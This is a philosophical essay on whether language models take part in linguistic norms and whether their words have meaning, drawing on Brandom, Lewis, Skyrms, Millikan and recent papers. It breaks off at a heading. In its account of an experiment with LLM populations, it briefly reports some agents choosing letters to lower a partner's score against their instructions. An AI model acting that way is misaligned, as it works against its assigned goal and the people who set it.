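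Brandom discussed artificial intelligence in his 2006 John Locke Lectures, published as *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He asked whether an algorithm could build the ability to talk out of simpler abilities that something unable to talk might have, and set aside whether machines could have feelings. A pupil who can multiply, subtract and follow the steps in order can do long division, for example, although none of those abilities is the ability to divide. Brandom took the central claim of artificial intelligence to be that the ability to talk can be broken down in the same way.

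Brandom doubted that anyone could assemble the ability to ignore the right things from abilities that an animal without language has. When a speaker learns something new, it might bear on any of the speaker's other commitments, and the speaker has to revise the right ones and leave the rest alone. Language makes this hard because it lets people define properties without limit. Jerry Fodor, for example, invented the "fridgeon", a particle that exists at a time when his fridge is switched on. Turning on the fridge makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon, and a sensible person ignores the change. An animal without language never has to ignore fridgeons, since it can't think of them. As an alternative, Brandom described training, in which a teacher repeatedly corrects a pupil's responses until the pupil can do something new, without a recipe that sets out the steps in advance.

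Language models bear on both halves of this argument. Their developers did rely on training, and nobody wrote a procedure for ignoring fridgeons. But a trained model runs by adding and multiplying numbers, which a machine can do without being able to talk. When a model revises the relevant parts of a plan and leaves the rest alone, it does by an algorithm what Brandom doubted an algorithm could do. He could answer that the model only behaves like someone who revises commitments, without having any. That would be a different objection, because the argument about fridgeons concerned an ability. Most of the critics who deny that chatbots take part in language no longer base their case on a missing ability.

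### Taking part and being used

The dispute about participation grew out of an older one over how symbols can be about things. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If a system relates symbols only to other symbols, it is hard to see what connects any of them to the world. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models. They imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller held that the octopus would fail to give a useful answer, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

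Gubelmann replies that the octopus might also have listened to two islanders who talk about nothing but fighting bears with sticks. It could then give excellent advice without any more contact with sticks. If a community's norms suffice to give words their meaning, as Gubelmann holds, grounding has nothing to add. This is a claim about the words, and Gubelmann leaves open whether a model understands them. In a footnote, Gubelmann adds that following a norm requires being able to decide not to follow it, which in factual speech often means being able to lie. The parrot doesn't meet this requirement, and Gubelmann doesn't say whether language models do.

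*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* replies to Gubelmann. It distinguishes participating in norms from being used by people within their practices, and says that participating requires experience, intentionality (having states that are about things) and accountability. If a chatbot outputs "Paris is the capital of France", the user who reads and repeats the sentence is accountable for it. The chatbot can't treat a reward in training as a reason, or consider whether to accept it. The reply takes Gubelmann to be relying on training with rewards, but Gubelmann's argument is about patterns that norms leave in written text.

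It also holds that Brandom's commitments presuppose conscious agency, but Brandom doesn't explain them that way. He separates sentience, the kind of awareness that people share with cats, from sapience, the ability to deal in reasons, and he explains language by sapience. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory. They point out that Brandom puts public norms before private mental content, so one can apply his theory to language models while staying neutral about whether the models have minds. They are too quick to reject truth-conditional theories of meaning partly on the ground that such theories would make models' output meaningless, since some of their opponents believe exactly that. But they are right that a requirement of experience needs its own defence and can't just be taken from Brandom's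 theory.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) sets a different requirement. On Fenoglio's account, a model supplies candidate moves, and people decide what standing those moves have. Only people enforce correctness and are accountable, and an output that no person takes up has no standing. Fenoglio argues that greater capability doesn't change this, because undertaking a commitment depends on position, not behaviour. A participant stands among others who can challenge it, penalise it and withdraw its entitlements. Fenoglio accepts that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion" as a result.

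Fenoglio relies on Kripke's sound argument that no fact about an isolated system determines how it ought to continue, but the argument applies equally to an isolated person. Nadia's "red" was a claim because Ben and others treat her as someone who makes claims, and Kripke's example doesn't show that people can treat only other people this way. The point about uptake doesn't distinguish models from people either, since a person's letter also goes unassessed if nobody opens it.

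The claim that models never keep score has weaker support. Fenoglio argues that scorekeeping requires participation in a practice of mutual assessment, but this is circular, because participation is what the argument was meant to settle. A chatbot that tells a user that two sentences in a draft contradict each other does at least something like what Ben did in the shop. Fenoglio can say that this is only another candidate move, which the user may accept or reject, but Nadia could also have rejected Ben's objection.

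Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the missing position. The asymmetry therefore looks less like a necessity and more like an arrangement people could change, as they did when they gave Deep Blue a seat, a colour and a clock. But a chess move requires nothing further of the player, whereas on Brandom's view someone must answer for a claim later. People do not now hold chatbots to their claims as they hold one another. This is the best reason for saying that chatbots are used in the practice but don't take part in it, and it concerns how people treat chatbots more than what chatbots are like.

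Leighton looks for the difference in the system. Leighton grants models a limited kind of participation, because they respond to norms, but denies that they own their commitments. Part of the evidence is behavioural. If a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, the model apologises and gives the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but it may say Sydney again in a new one. A model may also reason its way to one conclusion today and the opposite one tomorrow, without any pressure to reconcile them. On Leighton's account, a system owns its reasoning only if it identifies earlier reasoning as its own, treats it as a constraint on what it says next, and takes responsibility for resolving conflicts between the two.

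This argument gives critics and defenders something to look for, but it may prove less than Leighton wants. Some people with severe amnesia forget a correction within minutes and repeat the mistake. They are poor at keeping long-term commitments, but during a conversation they make claims, give reasons and take things back. So forgetting between conversations doesn't show that a model has no commitments within one. Leighton answers a similar point about added memory by saying that retrieving an earlier statement is not the same as owning it. That is true of retrieval from a filing cabinet, but if a system regularly used its earlier statements to find and fix its own inconsistencies, the critic would need to say what was still missing.

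Leighton's answer is reflexive self-awareness, a grasp of oneself as the one who made the claim. Leighton at one point calls this a difference in kind that better training will not remove, but elsewhere limits the analysis to current systems and current training methods. The second position is easier to defend, because the first would require showing that no training could produce this kind of self-awareness, and a description of how present models predict text can't show that.

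### Whether children pass

Any requirement on taking part should also give sensible results for children. Leighton uses a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie as a counterexample to Grice. The child communicates, but surely doesn't intend her father to recognise her intention and to respond partly because he recognises it. The same child is also a problem for Leighton's own conditions on ownership. A two-year-old can't defend a claim when someone challenges it, doesn't notice most of her inconsistencies, and has little sense that she is bound by what she said yesterday. Leighton can call her a limited participant, but Leighton also calls the chatbot a limited participant.

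*A Categorical Analysis* can more easily count the child as making a claim, since she has experiences and wants things. But the parrot has experiences too, and it wants the nut, so experience can't be what makes the child's "red" a claim and the parrot's a squawk, though it might be one condition among several. The child does badly on accountability, because nobody holds a two-year-old responsible for a false report about a scarf. Her parents may have to answer for the trouble it causes, much as a user answers for passing on a chatbot's mistake.

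Fenoglio's positional test may suit children best. Parents treat a toddler's words as claims before they fully are. They ask "Is it really red?" of a child who can't yet give a reason, and in time the child learns to give one. Sellars's picture of the learner who becomes a teacher describes the same process. But if being treated as a speaker helps a child become one, a critic who dismisses people's treatment of chatbots as projection has to explain why the same treatment works for children.

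Treating a child as a speaker changes the child. If she calls a lemon red and is corrected, she remembers it and her later speech shows it. Within a few years she is correcting other people and expecting them to listen. Treating a parrot as a speaker doesn't have this effect, however long the family keeps it up. Correcting a present-day chatbot usually changes only the rest of that conversation, although developers may later use the conversation in training. This difference in how they learn from correction is a reason to rank the chatbot below an older child as a participant in the practice, but it doesn't show that the chatbot isn't a participant at all.

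## Agents that settle on their own signals

Deep Blue, the parrot and today's chatbots all conform to norms that people established first, so any content in their outputs could be borrowed from people. Artificial agents that developed a code among themselves would have no earlier speakers to borrow content from. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis argued that signals can acquire meaning without anyone first agreeing in words on what they will mean. Much of the later work on machines that communicate uses versions of his simple signalling games.

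### One lantern or two

Lewis's best-known example comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church watches the British troops leave the city, by land or by sea, and hangs lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere, who can see the tower but not the troops, then warns people along either the road or the coast. Suppose both routes are equally likely, and each man scores 1 if the warning matches the route and 0 otherwise.

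The sexton can hang one lantern for land and two for sea, do the reverse, always hang one, or always hang two. Revere also has four plans, since he can read the lanterns either way, always choose the road, or always choose the coast. Of the sixteen pairs of plans, the two in which the men share a code always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time. Men who choose their plans at random therefore succeed half the time on average.

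The reverse code, with one lantern for sea, also yields 1. A single lantern has no natural connection with roads, and it signals the land route only because both men use it that way.

Information theory measures in bits how far a signal reduces uncertainty. Learning which of two equally likely routes the troops took removes 1 bit, so a lantern in a settled code carries 1 bit. If the sexton mistakes the route on one night in ten, a single lantern raises the probability of land from 0.5 only to 0.9. The uncertainty that remains is

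−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the lantern now carries about 0.53 bits. The average score falls only to 0.9, although the signal has lost nearly half its information.

A signal can carry information without having content. If the sexton uses one code and Revere reads the lanterns by the reverse code, each signal still carries a full bit about the route, but Revere goes the wrong way every night. The measure of information also doesn't identify false signals. When the sexton hangs one lantern and the troops come by sea, we would naturally call the signal false, but the figure of 0.53 bits shows only that lanterns and routes are less closely correlated than before.

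### When a regularity is a convention

Lewis thought that the lanterns have content because the two men have a convention. Not every regularity in behaviour is a convention. Everybody in a town may eat breakfast, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats the difference between conventions and mere regularities as the central philosophical problem about conventions. In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis set out six conditions that make a regularity a convention, which must hold in a population with at most a few exceptions.

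| Condition | Driving on the left | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone conforms to the regularity | Everyone drives on the left | Behaviour |
| 2. Everyone believes that the others conform | Drivers expect oncoming cars to keep left | Beliefs |
| 3. This belief gives everyone a good and decisive reason to conform | Drivers keep left because they expect others to | Acting or believing for a reason |
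| 4. People prefer that everyone conform, rather than all but one | Nobody wants even one driver on the right | Preferences |
| 5. Some alternative would also have met conditions 3 and 4 | Driving on the right would have worked, and nobody can do both | Beliefs and preferences they would have had |
| 6. All of this is common knowledge | Everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on | Common knowledge |

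Lewis explained common knowledge by what people have reason to believe, so drivers can have it without working through an endless series of thoughts about one another's thoughts.

Lewis then applied the definition to language. He treated a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. There are countless such functions, including one like English except that "red" means green and "green" means red. On Lewis's view, a population uses English rather than one of the others because it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in English. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes a passage in which being truthful means trying never to utter sentences that are untrue in the language. Being trusting means believing what other people's sentences mean in it. A speaker who wants to inform people has reason to tell the truth because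 listeners will believe it, and listeners have reason to believe it because speakers tell the truth.

Truthfulness in this sense differs from conforming to the truth norm. Maria's inventory of watches was wrong for once, so she told the guest something false, but she was trying to tell the truth and believed what she said. A self-driving car can keep left without believing anything, so for traffic only the conditions after the first require minds. For a language, condition 1 requires them too, because the regularity itself consists of trying and believing.

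Lewis therefore explains the content of words through beliefs that already have content. If artificial agents had to meet all six conditions, they would need content of their own before they could start a practice, so that content couldn't come from the practice. Jackman argues in *Convention and Language* that this order of explanation is wrong even for people. It requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", so that what each of them thinks doesn't depend on a language they share. But we often rely on a shared language when we say what someone thinks. In an example of Tyler Burge's, a patient says that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so we take him to have a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some ailment that he alone calls by that name. If a shared language partly determines what we believe, the content of its words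 can't be explained entirely by beliefs that had their content before it.

### Signals without beliefs

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied Lewis's games without assuming rational players. In *Signals* (2010) and earlier work, he showed that evolution or simple learning can produce a code among senders and receivers that have no beliefs.

One of the learning rules uses urns. The sender has an urn for each route, and each urn starts with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked "road" and one marked "coast". In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for that night's route and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and acts on the ball drawn. If the act matches the route, each returns the ball to its urn and adds another like it. If not, each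 only returns the ball.

After one success, the chance of succeeding in the next round rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. This advantage tends to grow, because each success makes the same draws more likely. Skyrms and three co-authors proved in 2009 that, in this smallest game, the urns approach a perfect code with probability 1. Which of the two codes they approach depends on early luck.

The result depends on the routes being equally likely. If the troops come by land on nine nights out of ten, a receiver who ignores the lanterns and always chooses the road scores 0.9, and some simulated populations get stuck at that strategy. With more than two routes, a population may end up using one signal for several of them.

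The urns meet condition 1, and the reverse code is an alternative of the kind in condition 5. The urns have no beliefs, reasons, preferences or knowledge. Skyrms identified a signal's content with the way it changes the probabilities of the possible states. This definition can apply to urns, but falsehood is again a problem. If the sender errs one time in ten, a single lantern has the content that the troops are 90 per cent likely to come by land, and that content isn't false even when they come by sea.

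Ruth Millikan's account handles error better. On her view, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for the signal to do its job in the normal way when acted on, and its job depends on why such signals have persisted. The pair still use one lantern because acting on it has succeeded when the troops came by land. One lantern is therefore false on a night when the troops come by sea, however often that happens. In Millikan's example, beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, a slap still means danger, because the true alarms kept the habit going.

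By this standard, even a pair of urns could have signals that are true or false, but it is less clear that the content would be entirely their own. Although nobody chose what one lantern would mean, a programmer chose what the lanterns are for by rewarding matches. Nobody chose the meaning or the purpose of the beavers' signals. Someone who thinks a system needs its own purpose to have its own content will therefore accept that the beavers have it but deny that the urns do.

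### Purposes and the norm of truth

*Deontic Intentionality* (Gabor 2024) develops Millikan's approach, starting from purposes and trying to derive a norm of truth from them. On this account, something has a purpose if it has some features rather than others because those features are better at bringing about a result. Evolution, learning and design can all produce purposes in this sense. A signal means that *p* if the sender's purpose in producing it is to get the receiver to do whatever the receiver's plans call for when *p* is true.

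Gabor's main example is a scout bee called Brad. A colony has a plan of the form "if there is nectar in this direction, send foragers there", with a branch for every direction, and Brad's dance is meant to select the right branch. Brad needn't be able to interpret the dance. If an accident in his brain makes him dance for the wrong place, the colony can still respond normally and act as if nectar were there, in which case the dance has a false content.

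A signal's content may be indefinite. Gabor accepts that the bees' dance means equally that there is nectar in a certain direction, that there is sugar there, and that foragers should go there, because the bees never treat these differently. But the dance doesn't mean "sugar, or some chemical that bees mistake for sugar", since finding the chemical never helped a colony to survive. People can draw finer distinctions because they act on them. Our ancestors found vitamins and food only together, but now that we can buy vitamins in bottles, we have different plans for each. In the same way, one lantern means both "they are coming by land" and "warn people along the road" as long as Revere has only one use for it. We should also expect artificial agents built for a single task to have signals with rather indefinite contents.

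Under Gabor's truth norm, one ought to believe that *p* if and only if *p*. To believe that *p* is to be prepared to signal that *p*, to others or to oneself, when trying to help with a task that depends on whether *p*. Brad has something like a belief, but it prepares him to help only one audience with one kind of plan, so only truths about food can be useful to him. Gabor argues that nobody can rule out a human use for any given truth, because people keep forming new groups with new projects and inventing new ways of finding things out. The norm therefore covers all truths for people, but only the truths they might need for other animals.

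Gabor considers the objection that many truths are useless, such as the number of times the letter "e" occurs in the dissertation. Others are hard to learn, or contradict the evidence a person has. Gabor replies that some later project might need even the number of e's, and that people may find better evidence or easier methods. Meanwhile, trying to believe the truth is no burden, since it only means being open to convincing evidence. That is plausible if trying requires so little, but it also makes the norm easy to satisfy. Someone who never counts the e's, but would accept a friend's count, satisfies it. Gabor also concedes that the argument depends on what is possible for all we know, and that later discoveries might narrow this range.

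On this reasoning, a pair of urns that signals about two routes resembles the bee. A system that people use for every sort of task has a much wider range of ends, so more truths bear on them. Whether the truth norm would bind it depends on whether those ends belong to the system or only to the people who use it. Gabor's distinction between what performs a function and what benefits from it is compatible with either answer.

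### Artificial populations

Researchers have built populations of agents that develop their own signals since the 1990s, when the computer scientist Luc Steels programmed agents to develop a shared vocabulary for positions in space. In 2016 Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni had two neural networks play a version of David Lewis's signaling game with photographs. One network saw two pictures, was told which one was the target, and sent a symbol. The other saw the pictures and the symbol and had to pick the target. The networks' signals were random at first, but with rewards for correct choices they developed a working code without any human text.

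Nobody had told the networks what the symbols should stand for. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni found in 2018 that networks trained on photographs could also play the game with images of random noise. The symbols evidently tracked visual features that have no names in English, rather than categories an observer might have guessed from the pictures, such as "dog" or "car". Gabor's account would predict this, because the receiver only had to tell one picture from another and never had to do anything with the objects pictured.

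Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents that had already learned human language. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, either one of three Llama models from Meta or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round a program picked two members at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's instructions included a record of its last five rounds.

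Groups of 24 agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, except those using Llama 2, the oldest model, which took longer. Groups of up to 200 agreed about as fast. The agents behaved much like the urns, but more decisively. In a version with just two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that matched its partner in the first round repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that did not match switched 97.3 per cent of the time.

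All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on the letter M, even though single agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often, so luck alone does not explain the choice. The preference appeared by the third round. Agents that had failed once with each letter went back to M 85 per cent of the time if they had tried M first, but went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time if they had tried Q first.

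Ashery and colleagues next took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other. They looked for the smallest minority that could get everyone else to switch.

| Model | Groups of 40 that settled on M | Minority needed to overturn M | Minority needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
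| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The entry "none" means that groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on Q drifted to M without any pressure. Lewis's condition 5 fails for this model and these letters, because agreement on Q would not have sustained itself. Agreement on M therefore looks less like a convention and more like a shared leaning that the game brought out. Claude's groups come much closer to Lewis's account of convention, since they could settle on either letter and both were equally hard to dislodge.

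The agents also don't seem to meet the conditions about beliefs and preferences. The instructions described a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and didn't mention a group, so no agent had any reason to hold beliefs about what a population did. The instructions also told each player to maximise its own points, but some agents chose a letter that would lose them points in order to lower their partner's score, which doesn't suggest a preference for general conformity. The regularity in the group arose anyway, as Skyrms would expect.

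### What the letters are about

These groups did establish a small practice, in which choosing M succeeds and choosing Q fails. But M has no content, because the game contains nothing for the letters to name, although Ashery and colleagues call them names. Like the greetings in Haugeland's argument, an agreed letter is correct only because everyone accepts it, so the members of a group that has settled on M can't all be wrong about M.

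To make a false signal possible, the experimenters would have to give one agent information that its partner needs but lacks, just as the sexton knows something that Revere needs to know. The networks that played with photographs met this condition, and so do the urns. The naming game has no state of the world that the signal must match, so it shows that a convention can exist without content.

Language models also don't provide a clean test of whether agents can found a practice from nothing, because they had already learned from human text what a game is, what a reward is and why partners might want to match, and the experimenters explained the rules in English. When the list of possible names contained the whole alphabet, agents with no history overwhelmingly chose A. To remove such associations, Ashery and colleagues repeated the two-name experiment with random strings of letters and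 digits, and the groups still reached agreement, again with a bias towards one string. They also point out that the payoffs don't favour any name, so an agent couldn't have learned from earlier examples which one would win. This answers the worry that the models already knew which name to choose, but they may still have taken their readiness to coordinate from people.

In a smaller test, the experimenters examined the first three rounds with a base version of Llama 3.1 to see whether further training had caused the bias towards one name. It hadn't, since the base model also developed such a bias. But after a round in which both players chose the same name, the base model repeated it only 69 per cent of the time for one name and 47 per cent for the other, compared with at least 99 per cent for the version trained to follow instructions. The comparison is rough because the two versions used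 different names, but it suggests that much of the habit of repeating a successful name, which holds these conventions together, came from training that people designed.

### People and chatbots as one population

Between people and chatbots, the trust half of Lewis's arrangement is in place, because people ask chatbots questions and act on the answers. Lewis's 1969 book required only truthfulness, and Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, asks whether Lewis had good reason to add trust later. In another post, *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, Schwarz describes having thought that trust is redundant wherever it is a correct requirement. If I expect you to say "it's raining" only when you believe it, I already have a reason to take your words as evidence of rain, unless I doubt your judgment about the weather. With machines, people can more easily have trust without expecting truthfulness.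 They trust a barometer without supposing that it believes anything or tries to tell the truth, and some may trust a chatbot in the same way.

Even a chatbot whose statements were all true wouldn't be truthful in Lewis's sense unless it was trying to state truths, partly because it expected people to believe it. Its developers do have that reason. They train chatbots to be accurate largely because users rely on the answers, and they would have little reason to continue if everyone stopped relying on them. People's trust therefore helps sustain the chatbot's accuracy, but it does so through the developers' decisions.

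One could look for the reason in the chatbot itself by changing what it has grounds to expect. If the sexton learned that Revere had the code backwards, he would hang two lanterns for land. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she reads every "yes" as "no", and it reverses its answers so that she ends up with the truth. It may be adjusting to how she will take them, as Lewis's account would predict of a truthful speaker, or it may just be following what looks like an instruction. A better test would be to let the chatbot discover her misunderstanding for itself and see whether it changes its wording without being asked.

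Chatbots' trust in users is also partial. If a user mentions that her train leaves at six, a chatbot will plan her afternoon around that time, which at least looks like trust. For Lewis, though, people believe one another because they expect one another to be truthful, so they become warier of someone who has misled them. A chatbot that accepts a false correction as readily as a true one is deferring to the user, whether or not she has been truthful. One that questions a departure time because it conflicts with the timetable she pasted in earlier comes closer to trusting in Lewis's sense. Common knowledge is missing on the human side as well, since people disagree about whether chatbots believe or try to do anything.

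The sentence about Madrid still has content despite this. Lewis's conditions allow exceptions, and a population with some liars and toddlers still uses English. A chatbot could be another exception, or it could be something English speakers use, like a printed timetable. Either way, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has the meaning that the convention among people gives it. On the weaker accounts of Skyrms and Millikan, the chatbot may play a larger part, since its outputs persist partly because people succeed when they act on them. It would then send signals in the sense that a scout bee does.

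Lewis allows for only a few exceptions. If chatbots came to write most of the English that people read, and still didn't meet the conditions, the convention would hold among people but not among the sources of most of their reading. Readers could then no longer believe a sentence just because they expect its author to be trying to tell the truth. They would need another reason, such as the developer's track record or a check against the facts.

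## A model trained only to predict text

Given the words "The capital of Spain is", a base model will usually continue with "Madrid". Unlike a chatbot, it has not been trained to answer people, so if the text looks like the start of a list of capitals, it may go on to Portugal and France. It was trained to predict what text is likely to come next, and "Madrid" is likely because most people who write that sentence know the answer and want to give it.

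Likely text can be false. Lightning hits some tall buildings many times a year, but the likely word after "Lightning never strikes the same place" is "twice". That would be so even if nobody believed the saying, because a writer who wants to correct it has to repeat it first. In training, the penalty for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the actual next word. When that word is "twice", a probability of 0.99 gives a penalty of about 0.01 bits, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. Training therefore makes the model more likely to produce the false sentence.

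Stone and Stojnić note that text on the internet is full of misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Well-informed writers also write falsehoods on purpose. If a boastful uncle in a story gets every capital wrong, a good predictor should supply another wrong capital. So a base model conforms to a norm of truth only where the writers it imitates do. If its sentence about lightning has as much content as its sentence about Madrid, that content can't come from the model's conformity to truth. Some philosophers, however, deny that either sentence has any content.

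### What the octopus lacked

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the forms of language can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islanders and then takes the place of one of them. At first the octopus does well, because evening small talk only has to be coherent. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has never come across rope or coconuts, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which the other islander used to send in reply to messages about ropes and nails. She may well accept this. Bender and Koller expected the deception to fail only when a bear attacks her and she asks for help. When they gave her plea to GPT-2, a base model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

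The argument has failed as a forecast of performance, because current models give sensible advice about bears. Gubelmann's extension of the thought experiment helps to explain why. In it, the octopus also overhears experts on bears, and this extra text supplies what it lacked. Gubelmann also cites Sahlgren and Carlsson's point that most people would be no help against a bear either, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand English. Contact with sticks is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the test.

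The extension doesn't settle whether the octopus's messages have content. Suppose the better-informed octopus sends "Hold the sticks above your head and back away", and the islander survives. Bender and Koller could still say that she alone made sense of the message, because she assumed that its sender meant something by it. But their own definitions allow for more than that. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, but they also recognise conventional meaning, which an expression has in every context because of the language it belongs to. The octopus may have no intent, but the islander can only make sense of its advice by using what the words conventionally mean in English.

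Their argument was about what the octopus could learn. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that whether its words are connected to things in the world is a different question. A word might be about sticks even if whatever produced it could never pick out a stick.

### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that even the words have content. Their argument rests on two premises:

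1. What someone or something utters has a literal meaning only if the producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sport. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to call her statement false, although the sentence has a true reading that her listeners would naturally choose. They conclude that "bat" meant the animal because she intended the animal. They also think the speaker's intention determines whether "There is something in the boot" belongs to British English, where it may be about a car, or to Canadian English, where it may be about footwear. More generally, they argue that any string of sounds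 could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to select one of them.

These intentions needn't be conscious plans, since small children can talk without making such plans. An implicit intention, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, is a link between a thought and the words it produces. If Sita says "bat" because of a thought that contains her concept of the animal, she implicitly intends the animal.

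Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models have no such links. Software cuts the text into fragments according to how often they occur, without regard to meaning. It gives "bat" the same number whether a zoologist or a cricketer wrote it. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything in the network represents its numbers as standing for words. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on what she remembers about the trains, whereas a model, on their view, has only memories of which fragments tend to occur together.

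The point about "bat" applies only to the first stage of processing. The network then recomputes the numbers for each word based on the words around it. In Stone and Stojnić's example, training pushes occurrences of "racket" near "serve" and "fault" in one direction and those near "din" and "banging" in another, because keeping them apart improves the predictions. So the state that leads a model to print "bat" after a question about flying mammals differs from the one that leads it to print "bat" after a question about cricket.

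Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that these states only reflect which words tend to occur together. But they describe an implicit intention as an internal state that corresponds to a meaning and explains the choice of words. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has such states, because a description of the training task can't rule them out. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in records of Othello games, yet it developed states that tracked the board. The premise about models is therefore less secure than the premise about intentions.

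Some philosophers hope to avoid appealing to intentions by identifying a word's meaning with its role in reasoning, which a model can learn from text. The easiest case is "and", which lets us infer the joined sentence from its two parts, and either part from the joined sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND-gate fits the same pattern, since its output is on only when both its inputs are on. They say the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if the things joined can be true or false. They are right, but to conclude that a model's "and" is meaningless, they must also assume that the model's sentences aren't true or false, which is what their two premises were meant to establish.

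### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen ask what makes a person's words differ from marks that only look like words. In their example, ants crawling through sand happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same sentence. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel, not the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, proved that result. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have said nothing about him.

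Luke's knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Suppose he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. His one substantial belief about "Peano" is then true of Gödel. But his message is still about Peano, because he learned the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment makes the same point about ordinary nouns. Twin Earth is just like our planet except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but each population's word would have referred to the liquid on its own planet.

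A base model is trained on strings with histories of this kind. "Madrid" is in the training text because people lived in the city, visited it and wrote about it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model doesn't need access to this history for its words to refer, just as Luke doesn't need access to the history of "Peano". They conclude only that if a model belongs to a linguistic community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to Peano. They find no decisive argument about whether it does belong, but they count the ordinary way models like ChatGPT interact with people as evidence that it does. A base model running unattended offers less of this evidence.

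Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a word's reference takes an intention too. Saul Kripke, who helped develop the historical view of names, required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others did. Someone who hears people call the emperor "Napoleon" and then gives the name to a pet aardvark is now using it for the aardvark. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed dropping the intention and having a name refer to the main source of the information attached to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, and if Muhammad Ali dominates the training text, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to Ali.

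These examples show that history can't fix the reference of a name that has several histories, but they leave open whether something other than an intention could determine which history applies. When a name has only one history, this problem hardly arises. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think that if any intention is needed, it is very slight, such as a general intention to belong to the community.

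Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. The term comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a name from its consumers. Producers can recognise the thing named and deal with it directly, so they can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers rely on information that producers have supplied. The people who live in Madrid are producers of its name, and someone who has only read about the city is a consumer. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle". Grindrod's view accepts part of the sceptics' case, since the model depends entirely on other people's dealings with the world, but consumers still use names to refer.

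Evans required speakers to show that they intended to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which of several practices they were using. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that what comes after an utterance might settle which practice is in use instead. For example, if the message about the credit score goes on to give the customer's address, that could make it a message about the customer.

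Grindrod also applies Millikan's account of signals to words. A word's function is whatever use has kept people reproducing it, and a particular occurrence is meaningful if that function helps explain why the word appeared there. Such functions explain nothing about the ants' trail, and little about the output of a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. But a large model has picked up much of what leads people to write "Madrid", including the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, so the word's function is part of the reason the model prints it. Grindrod concedes that the function influences the model's output differently than it influences human speech, through a huge statistical analysis of past use.

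None of this gives the model content of its own. Grindrod argues that a network could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words were about nothing, so prediction alone doesn't give its internal states the function of representing the world. On this view, the words a model produces have content even if its internal states don't.

### Selecting a word without intending it

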